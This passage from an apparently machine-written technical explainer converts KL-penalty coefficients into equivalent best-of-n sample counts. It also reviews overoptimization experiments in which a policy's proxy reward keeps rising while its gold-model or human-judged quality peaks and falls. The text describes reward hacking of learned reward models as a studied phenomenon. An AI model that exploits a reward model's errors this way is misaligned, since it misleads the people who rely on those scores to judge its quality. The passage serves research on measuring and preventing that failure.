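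Dividing by m can also hide a large difference between whole responses. A total divergence of 100 nats over 10,000 tokens is only 0.01 nats per token, and the theorems would allow the total to grow in proportion to the square root of m. Suppose each token's score is normally distributed. The tilted policy's total reward then has the same standard deviation as the reference policy's, which is proportional to the square root of m. The reward of the best of exponentially many samples varies much less, because it nearly always falls close to the highest level that n samples can reach. With 100 tokens and 0.1 nats per token, n is about 22,000, and the standard deviation of the best-of-n reward is less than a third of the tilted policy's. The total divergence between the two policies is about 0.9 nats. Each tenfold increase in length adds a little over 1 nat to that total, although the divergence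 per token keeps falling.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies on single draws from randomly generated distributions, with the log-probability under a second random distribution as the reward. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the policies differed by at most 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result, which they called striking, may depend on how the random rewards are generated. A common way to make a random distribution is to draw uniform random numbers and rescale them to sum to one. The logs of those numbers have almost exactly the log-quantile shape for which the policies coincide, so this method, if they used it, would partly explain the close match.

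### Similar trade-offs from different policies

Researchers usually compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against K. Two methods can have almost the same curve and still produce different policies.

Gui and colleagues found the highest possible win rate for a given K by using the quantile u as the reward, since u is the chance of beating a fresh reference sample. The optimal policy then has a density proportional to exp(u/β). At equal K, its win rate exceeds that of best-of-n by less than one percentage point, and the difference is greatest at n = 2. They therefore call best-of-n "essentially optimal" in the trade-off between win rate and K.

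Drawing a random number of samples can bring the policies even closer. If the number of samples follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the chance that none scores above quantile u is exp(−μ(1−u)), which is exponential in u like the optimal density. The match is not exact because a method has to draw at least one sample. Best-of-Poisson, the version in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), uses at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted policy when the reward is the quantile.

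Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the policies differ much more clearly than their trade-off curves do. The reference policy has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Counting ties as half a win, these responses beat a fresh reference sample with probabilities 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two, which does not fit its definition.) The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted policy that has the same K and uses these win probabilities as the reward.

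| | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy, β = 0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 30% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Middle response | 60% | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Best response | 10% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| K (nats) | 0 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Win rate | 50% | 71.7% | 72.4% |

The win rates differ by less than one point, but the tilted policy gives the worst response five times as often. If that response is dangerous, best-of-4 is much safer. The tilted policy is also worse if the reward model has wrongly ranked a bad response at the top, because it returns the top-ranked response more often. If the harmful response were ranked elsewhere, best-of-4 could be the worse choice. A developer therefore couldn't decide which policy to prefer from K and the win rate alone.

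Resampling until the response is one of the upper two gives a win rate of 65% at 0.36 nats, whereas the tilted policy reaches about 70% at the same K. Trade-off curves can therefore show that a method is inefficient, even though they do not identify a policy.

Yang and colleagues proved a bound that connects the two comparisons. If a policy stays within the tilted policy's KL budget and its average reward is at most ε lower, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. In the three-response example, the shortfall is 0.0077 and β is 0.235, so the bound is 0.033 nats. With β = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.05 would allow a divergence of up to 1 nat. The smaller the coefficient, the more closely the rewards have to agree before we can conclude that the policies are similar.

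### Samples needed to imitate a policy

Soft best-of-n, the randomized version of best-of-n, has both a coefficient β and a sample count n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that it approaches ordinary best-of-n as β falls and, for a fixed β, the tilted policy as n grows. The coefficient determines which tilted policy it approaches, and n determines how close it gets.

The KL bound from Aminian and colleagues makes this visible. For rewards between 0 and R, it is

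K ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1) · exp(−R/β)) )

As n grows, the right-hand side levels off at R/β, whereas the K of ordinary best-of-n can keep rising with log n.

In the earlier example of programs with a 10% pass rate and β = 0.5, the tilted policy passes 45% of the time. Ordinary best-of-6 passes 47% of the time, but soft best-of-6 passes only 30%. With 100 samples, ordinary best-of-n almost always passes, while soft best-of-n passes 44% of the time, close to its limit of 45%. The tilted policy is equivalent to 5.7 samples of ordinary selection, but soft best-of-n needs about 100 samples to come within a percentage point of the tilted policy's pass rate.

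This limit on selection can help when the reward is poor. Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, using prompts designed to expose safety failures and a language model to judge true quality. With the weaker of two reward models, performance fell at large n, and softer selection made the drop smaller.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general answer to how many samples imitation needs. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by drawing samples from another and weighting each by the ratio of the two densities. The paper shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(K) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate.

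"About" allows a wide margin here. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem for estimates of a rare event's probability. With exp(K+t) samples, the expected relative error is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P( log density ratio > K + t/2 )

where the probability is under the target distribution. Getting the first term down to 5% takes t = 12, or about 160,000 times exp(K) samples. That is what the theorem needs for its guarantee, and an actual estimate may need far fewer. The second term is small only if the log density ratio rarely rises far above its average, K. For best-of-n with large n, the ratio usually stays within a nat or two of K. For the programs with K = 0.41, the rule suggests 1.5 samples, which would usually not include even one passing program. The rule is a guide to the order of magnitude when K is large, and it is of little use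 when K is small.

Researchers also use reweighting to study a penalized policy without training one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* approximates the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 reference responses per prompt. The KL measured within a pool of this size cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, however small β is. Well before that limit, a few high-reward responses have most of the total weight, and the estimate depends heavily on which ones are in the pool.

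The exp(K) samples needed for imitation measure something different from the exp(K+1) samples that best-of-n uses to reach the same K, though the formulas are similar. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples in best-of-n adds 6.9 nats and selects much harder for reward. The same increase in soft best-of-n at a fixed β mostly makes the approximation to the tilted policy more accurate. The imitation count also applies to changes that have nothing to do with reward. If a developer trains a model to answer in French, without selecting for a higher score, and its K is 10 nats, imitating it with samples from the original model would take tens of thousands of draws.

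## Converting a coefficient into a number of samples

For most rewards, no best-of-n policy is the same as the tilted policy. We can still convert β into a number of samples by finding the n at which best-of-n has the same K as the tilted policy. The conversion is a chain:

β → tilted policy → K → n

The first link reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β). The log density ratio of the resulting policy is r/β − log Z, and averaging this over the tilted policy's own responses gives the second link:

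K = E_β[r]/β − log Z

For the third link, we solve log n − (n−1)/n = K for n. When n is above 3, exp(K+1) − 1 is within 0.2 of the solution.

Each β gives only one n. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as 1/β increases, K rises at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. K therefore grows as β shrinks, unless every response has the same reward.

### The scale of the reward

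Because only the ratio r/β matters, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z cancels it.

The equivalent number of samples depends on the spread of the rewards relative to β. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, up to ten thousand times the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for summarization. Its reward was a negative mean squared error, which took large values, so the coefficients had to be large to have any effect. The penalty was therefore not ten thousand times stricter. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the open-instruct training code also uses a fixed β of 0.05 today. We can't infer from the shared coefficient that its runs optimize as hard as the 2020 summarization runs unless the rewards have a similar spread.

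Many developers rescale their rewards, which again changes the meaning of β. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes normalizing rewards to zero mean and unit variance within each training batch. The batch comes from the policy in training, not from the reference policy. If scores become less spread out as the policy improves, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences, so the same β permits more optimization than it did at the start.

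*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an optional step that divides the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. This changes r/β if the code does it before subtracting the KL penalty, but not if the code divides the reward and the penalty together.

The way developers select training data can also change the scale. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training that over-represents rewarded samples by a factor α without correcting for it. This amplifies the reward but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient is β/α. In simulated training with α above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, because the effective penalty was weaker than the one set.

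### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the reference policy's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

exp( −(r−m)²/(2σ²) ) · exp( r/β ) ∝ exp( −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) )

The tilted distribution is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by σ²/β. This is a case of a more general rule in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026). For suitable rewards, tilting a distribution in an exponential family, such as the normal family, only shifts its parameter.

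The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means, divided by 2σ². Here that is

K = σ²/(2β²)

When σ/β is 1, K is 0.5 nats and n is about 3.3. When σ/β is 2, K is 2 nats and n is about 19. At 3, K is 4.5 nats and n is about 244, and at 4, K is 8 nats and n is about 8,100.

Halving β quadruples K, which raises exp(K) to the fourth power. Because n is roughly e times exp(K), the new n is about n⁴/20 when n is large. For example, going from σ/β = 3 to 6 raises n from 244 to about 178 million. Lowering β by only 10% from the same starting point raises n to about 700, and an error of similar size in measuring σ would change n by a similar factor.

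*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human ratings were best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. Even a twofold difference in the coefficient can mean a large difference in the number of samples. If the rewards were normally distributed and 0.02 corresponded to 19 samples, 0.01 would correspond to 8,100.

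The formula can also give absurd answers. With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, K is 200 nats and n is about 10⁸⁷, while with σ = 0.1 the same coefficient gives 19 samples. In the first case, the tilted policy's average reward would be 20 standard deviations above the reference policy's. Developers could not sample responses with rewards that high to check whether the distribution is still normal there. Training may also stop well short of the tilted policy.

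Some training methods periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, k rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as one round from the original reference with coefficient β/k. If σ/β = 1, each round is equivalent to 3.3 samples, and four rounds are equivalent to one round with σ/β = 4, or 8,100 samples. Four rounds of best-of-3.3 would give only 3.3⁴, or about 120. Sample-equivalents matched on K therefore don't multiply across rounds as they do for best-of-n.

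*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these resets with a schedule that kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. Both have the same optimum in each round, and so the same n, but the resets performed better. The researchers attribute this to resets keeping the policy close to the region where the reward model was good in the previous round.

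### Rewards with other shapes

For weak tilts, those equivalent to an n of about 2 or less, the normal formula works for almost any reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that when β is large, the KL divergence between the tilts of two bounded rewards is about the variance of the difference between those rewards, divided by 2β². If one reward is constant, its tilt is the reference policy, and the expression becomes σ²/(2β²). For larger n, the shape of the reward distribution matters a great deal.

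Suppose the reward is the quantile u itself, which is uniform from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues give the K of the tilted policy in closed form. With c = 1/β,

K = ((c−1)·e^c + 1)/(e^c − 1) − log( (e^c − 1)/c )

For small β, this is almost exactly log(1/β) − 1, so n is about 1/β − 1. A coefficient of 0.1 gives about 9 samples, and 0.05 gives about 19. Halving β therefore roughly doubles n, whereas if the reward were normally distributed, it would raise n to nearly the fourth power.

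The quantile has a standard deviation of 0.29, so at β = 0.1 the ratio σ/β is 2.9. A normal reward with the same ratio would give 174 samples instead of 9. This difference follows from the rate formula. Tilting never reduces the variance of a normal reward, so K keeps rising quickly. The quantile cannot exceed 1, so the tilted policy's rewards concentrate just below that limit and further tilting changes little.

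Heavier tails have the opposite effect. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, σ/β = 0.9 gives K = 6.7 nats and about 2,200 samples, whereas a normal reward gives 2.9 samples. As σ/β approaches 1, K grows without limit. A real model has finitely many responses of a given maximum length, so its K stays finite, but it can rise as steeply. Reward models usually end in a linear layer, and Mroueh points out that this leaves their scores unbounded. We therefore have to measure the reward distribution rather than assume its shape.

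*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* assumes uniform rewards and argues that this loses little generality, because one can convert any reward to its quantile. The argument holds for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of rewards. In penalized training, the conversion changes the tilted policy, so a coefficient chosen for raw scores does not carry over to quantiles.

### Three ways to match

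So far we have matched the policies on K. We could also choose n so that the best-of-n policy has the same mean reward as the tilted policy, or the same win rate against the reference policy. For normally distributed rewards, the resulting values of n are quite different.

| σ/β | n by K | n by mean reward | n by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 19 | 27 | 12 |
| 3 | 244 | 440 | 58 |
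| 4 | 8,100 | 18,500 | 427 |

At σ/β = 2, the tilted policy's mean reward is 2 standard deviations above the reference policy's. The average maximum of n normal draws has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it as 1.998 standard deviations for n = 27 and 2.014 for n = 28, so matching the mean reward takes about 27 samples. Matching the win rate takes fewer. The difference in reward between a tilted sample and a reference sample is normal with mean 2σ and standard deviation √2·σ, so the tilted sample wins 92.1% of the time. The best of n samples beats a reference sample with probability n/(n+1), and setting this equal to 0.921 gives n ≈ 12.

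Matching on mean reward never gives a smaller n than matching on K. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper on image-generation models whose proof applies to any distribution, shows that the tilted policy has the lowest K of any policy with at least its mean reward. Any other policy with the same mean reward has a higher K, and the excess is exactly that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. For example, best-of-27 has a K of about 2.33 nats, a third of a nat more than the tilted policy with the same mean reward.

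Win rate, by contrast, favors best-of-n. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n has nearly the highest possible win rate for its K. The normal tilt does considerably worse at the same K. Its rewards remain as spread out as the reference policy's, so it still returns a response below the reference median about one time in 44, compared with about one in 500,000 for best-of-19.

The tilted policy also produces extreme scores more often. At σ/β = 2, 16% of its responses score more than 3 standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 2.5% for best-of-19. Best-of-n would need n = 128 to return such responses as often. If the highest scores are the ones most likely to be errors of the reward model, then describing the policy as equivalent to 19 samples understates its exposure to those errors.

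The three matches nearly agree for the quantile reward, each giving about 9 samples at β = 0.1. They agree exactly for the log-quantile reward because the policies are the same.

Matching on K is the right choice for measuring how far the policy has moved, as with a KL budget. It also puts a penalized run on the same axis as published best-of-n results. Matching on mean reward is suited to comparing how much proxy reward each method obtained, for example when a developer wants to know how many samples would give the same average score without training. However, a few very high scores can dominate that average.

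The win rate suits comparisons where people or models choose between two answers, and it does not depend on the reward's units. It works poorly for heavy optimization, because n = w/(1−w) becomes very sensitive to small changes in the win rate w as w approaches 1. A measured win rate of 99.8%, give or take 0.1 percentage points, could mean anything from about 330 to 1,000 samples.

The mean reward also gives a lower bound on K when the effective β is unknown. If the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh proves that a policy with divergence K can raise the mean by at most σ√(2K), a limit the normal tilt reaches exactly. A run that raised the mean proxy reward by 3 standard deviations must therefore have a K of at least 4.5 nats, however it was trained.

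### Estimating n from scored samples

In practice, we don't need to know the shape of the distribution. A pool of scored samples from the reference policy is enough to estimate n without training anything:

1. Choose a set of prompts. For each one, draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward used in training, after any rescaling.
2. Give each response the weight w = exp(r/β), divided by the sum of exp(r/β) over the pool.
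3. Compute K = log N + Σ w·log w.
4. Solve log n − (n−1)/n = K for n.
5. Record n for each prompt, along with the largest weight in the pool.

Suppose a pool has four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1. The weights are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. K is 0.44 nats, and n is about 3. A real pool must be far larger.

We can use the same pool to match on mean reward or win rate. The tilted policy's mean reward is Σ w·r, and its win rate is Σ w·u, with ties counted as half a win. We can estimate the mean reward of best-of-n by averaging the highest reward over subsets of n responses.

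In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias followed the first three steps to check whether their findings for best-of-n also held for penalized training. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate a pool of 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts, then averaged K over the prompts.

#### Pool size

Because K within a pool cannot exceed log N, the recipe can never give more than about e·N samples, or 22,000 for a pool of 8,192. The estimate of K becomes too low well before it reaches that limit. For normal rewards and a pool of this size, it stays close to the true 2 nats at σ/β = 2. At σ/β = 3, it averages roughly 4 nats instead of 4.5, which converts to about 150 samples instead of 244. At σ/β = 4, it averages a little under 6 nats instead of 8, which makes n roughly a tenth of the correct 8,100.

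The error is in the unsafe direction because it makes the optimization look weaker than it is. The log 2 guarantee from Phan and colleagues limits only overestimates, and their numerical search suggests the largest possible average excess is closer to 0.15 nats. They also found that averaging over 64 separate pools gave a close estimate of the expected value. Averaging reduces the noise but not the downward bias, so combining the responses into one large pool is better.

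#### Dominance by a few responses

It is a warning sign if a few responses in the pool have most of the weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes monitoring an effective sample size, N/exp(K), with K estimated from the pool. For 8,192 responses, the effective sample size is about 1,100 if the estimate of K is 2 nats and about 150 if it is 4 nats.

Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against checks that rely on the reweighted estimate, including estimates of KL. They suggest averaging the largest weight over repeated pools and accepting the pool size only if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. With normal rewards and 8,192 responses, the largest weight averages about 0.3% at σ/β = 1, 4% at σ/β = 2 and 16% at σ/β = 3. A 1% threshold therefore correctly rejects the pool at σ/β = 3, but it also rejects the pool at σ/β = 2, where it is stricter than we need for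 K.

They also give a counterexample to their own test, restated here in terms of rewards. Suppose a prompt has a million equally likely responses, all with the same reward except one, which scores 13.8β higher. With β = 0.05, that is an advantage of 0.69 points. The tilted policy returns that response half the time, but a pool of 8,192 samples misses it 99% of the time. When that happens, all the weights are equal, the test passes, and the recipe gives K = 0 and n = 1. The true K is 6.2 nats, which converts to about 1,360 samples. A response that the reward model badly overrates could be this rare.

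#### Differences between prompts

An average K can be misleading because the equivalent n varies from prompt to prompt, whereas best-of-n itself uses the same n for every prompt. Suppose rewards are normal, with σ/β = 1 on half the prompts and σ/β = 3 on the other half. The average K is 2.5 nats, which converts to 32 samples, but the policy is equivalent to best-of-3.3 on the first half and best-of-244 on the second. A report should therefore give the range of n across prompts, or at least the median and a high percentile.

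Developers can reduce these differences by normalizing rewards separately for each prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for image generation by keeping a running mean and standard deviation for every prompt. If the reward distributions then have the same shape, one β gives the same n for every prompt. But normalization also magnifies small reward differences on prompts where all the responses are about equally good, and those differences may be mostly noise.

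Without normalization, a training run may depart furthest from the recipe's estimate on prompts where rewards vary little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training gradient for a prompt vanishes as the variance of its penalized reward approaches zero. When that variance is small, the policy changes slowly on the prompt and may still be far from the tilted policy when training ends.

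## What overoptimization experiments show in these units

We can tell from a sample count how hard someone optimized the proxy reward, but not whether the true reward improved. Researchers test this by increasing the optimization in steps and measuring the true reward at each step. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind and fitted curves that predict the K at which true reward peaks.

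### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model. They labeled pairs of responses by which one the gold model scored higher, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so K kept growing during training. They rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averages 0 and the variance is 1.

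One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored much higher than the sponge on the proxy (0.90 against 0.23) but much lower on the gold model (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which scored higher than the sponge on both models. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

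### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of K, and R the average gain in gold score over the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

They fitted the constants a and b separately for each method.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains the early rise in proportion to √K by showing that the average gain in a normally distributed reward is at most σ√(2K), or 1.41·d when σ = 1. The reinforcement learning formula exceeds this limit at very small d, because −log d grows without bound as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails there, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

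For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The peak is therefore at

K* = a² / (4b²)

and the gain there is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as a/(2b), which is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where K is four times K*.

The paper plots a and b but does not list their values. The position of the peak depends only on a/b, so the table gives the equivalent number of samples for a range of ratios.

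| a/b | K at the peak (nats) | Samples at the peak | Samples at which the gain returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 147 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 147 | 24 million |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 200 billion |
| 6 | 9 | 22,000 | 10¹⁶ |

The sample count at the peak is very sensitive to the ratio a/b. Raising the ratio from 5 to 5.5 moves the peak from 1,400 samples to 5,200, so constants read off a plot give only the order of magnitude. Converting K to samples adds no further error, even on prompts where the best-of-n formula overestimates K, because Gao and colleagues used that formula to calculate K from n, and inverting it recovers the original n.

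The peak is also broad. At half of K*, best-of-n has 91% of the maximum gain, and at twice K* it has 83%. With a/b = 5, those points correspond to 61 and 730,000 samples. A developer who chose 61 samples instead of 1,400 would lose little average gold reward.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

K* = exp( 2(a/b − 1) )

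with a gain of b·√K*. Each increase of 0.5 in a/b multiplies K* by e. The decline is slower than for best-of-n: at four times K*, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its maximum gain, while best-of-n has lost all of it. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL for the same effect, so a peak from one curve cannot set a limit for the other method.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, but the extrapolation was smaller than the 60-fold increase in n makes it seem, because K rises only from 5.9 to 10 nats and d by only 30%.

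### The size of the reward model and the policy

As the proxy reward model gets larger, b falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so the gold score peaks at a larger KL divergence and reaches a higher value. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changes with size, so Gao and colleagues could use one value for every proxy. If a/b is 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats. A larger reward model that lowers b by 20% would move the peak to 70 nats and raise the maximum gain by about half. For best-of-n, a also changes smoothly with size. More preference data also improves gold scores, though the constants follow a less regular pattern.

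A safe number of samples for one reward model can therefore be far too many for a smaller one. Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less because it started with better answers, but both peaked at almost the same K and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They suggest one explanation based on the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, in which the reference policy is the prior. A larger policy may be a more accurate prior, while the evidence from the reward model stays the same. Best-of-n selection depends only on n and the ranking, so a larger policy does not increase the selection pressure at the same n. The peak could still move if the proxy ranked the larger policy's responses less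 accurately, but that does not seem to have happened. The experiment used only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

### Interpreting the constants

Gao and colleagues relate a and b to a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of each proxy gain that is real is

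Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of each gain in the proxy is real. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this noise cannot produce a peak. Gao and colleagues therefore associate it with the coefficient a, which falls further below the slope of the proxy score as the noise increases.

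They attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model's scores become less reliable because optimization produces responses unlike its training data, such as much longer answers. A larger reward model has a smaller b, which they interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar responses.

In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality because both depend on a third factor, such as how informative the answer is. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

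The experiments did not vary these causes separately, so the match between constants and causes is only an interpretation. A reader of Gao and colleagues' online summary doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. Gao replied that part of regressional Goodhart could be separated, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward:

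r(y) = β · log( q(y)/p(y) ) + β · log Z

When we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, log Z cancels, so the difference in reward is β times the difference in their log density ratios. DPO treats this as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response, and adjusts q to fit the labelers' choices. For log odds of 1, the log density ratios must differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1 and by 50 nats at β = 0.02. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference.

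β alone cannot give a sample count here, because tilting the reference policy by the implicit reward, β·log(q/p), returns q at any β. We have to measure K and convert that.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as K increased. In many 6.9-billion-parameter runs, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO reached lower K at the same β and overoptimized less, and the win rate of its largest model declined little or not at all.

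The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and reached a much higher K than the larger models at the same β. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models also overoptimized sooner in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The result therefore need not contradict their finding about policy size.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a peak but are not enough to tell which formula is right.

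DPO can overoptimize even though it never queries a reward model on new responses. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose the dataset compares two equally likely responses twice, and each wins once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy keeps them equally likely, even if it gives nearly all its probability to a third response that no one has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

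*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later found the same pattern with a gold reward model as the judge. Standard methods peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as K rose.

### Later experiments

Later experiments have largely reproduced the rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* repeated the best-of-n experiment with 12,600 responses to each prompt, 44-million-parameter proxies and a gold model trained on human preferences. Some proxies produced a peak, while others were so poor that the reference policy was the best choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found a peak with ordinary best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found overoptimization in most standard methods across three proxy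 sizes. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in training runs in which the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

#### Is there only one peak?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking* also states a theorem that, as n increases, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1. The curve has at most one peak if the average true reward at each proxy quantile rises and then falls just once as the quantile increases. Without that condition, a developer who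 stops at the first decline may miss a higher peak.

#### Where the peak comes

The K at the peak varies widely. The 2022 OpenAI note put it at about 10 nats for reinforcement learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy with PPO, using small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round of training, gold scores collapsed below zero only beyond about 200 nats, or 10⁸⁷ samples.

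Changing the reward can move the peak or remove it. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual responses, and its version of best-of-n kept improving as n grew. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on this model performed well despite a large K, while policies trained on the ordinary proxy performed badly. Whether a high K is harmful therefore depends on how the reward model scores the responses that the policy reaches.

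#### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if developers collected new preferences and retrained the reward model several times during training. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the distances add up, and a and b stay the same. The total gain is then

k · (d/k) · ( a − b·log(d/k) ) = d · ( a − b·log d + b·log k )

which is b·d·log k more than a single round would give.

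Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining. Overoptimization shrank, but a little remained, and most versions improved little after the third round. The most reliable version pooled all the comparisons and restarted from the reference policy in each round, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. When they continued from the previous policy, policies that had overoptimized did not recover, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Retraining therefore helped, as predicted, but the assumptions behind the formula did not hold.

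#### Current models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. Its theory for the √K rise assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but in the four prompts it examined, the rewards were skewed towards low scores. The main fits relate the best achievable gold score to the amount of preference data and do not test Gao and colleagues' formulas for the decline.

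A weaker penalty does not always take a run as far as the peak in gold rating. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories using online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a judge model chooses the better one in each pair. Of the five values of β they tested, from 0.1 to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating. Other runs did pass a peak. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo and then fell to 501.

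Reading the KL values logged in the β test as nats per response would make a strongly optimized policy look almost unoptimized. The best gold rating at β = 0.002 came with a logged value of 0.887, which on that reading equals about 5.5 samples. But the ratings imply that this policy would beat its starting point at least 98% of the time, and a policy with a K of 0.887 nats can do so at most about 85% of the time. The logged values had been smoothed, and may also be averages per token.

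Raychev and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues that larger reward models help, even when the judge is larger than the policy. With judges that reasoned first, larger policies peaked earlier in training. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run, around step 460. Because these peaks are measured in training steps, we can't tell whether the larger policies also peaked at a lower K.

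### What the gold models leave out

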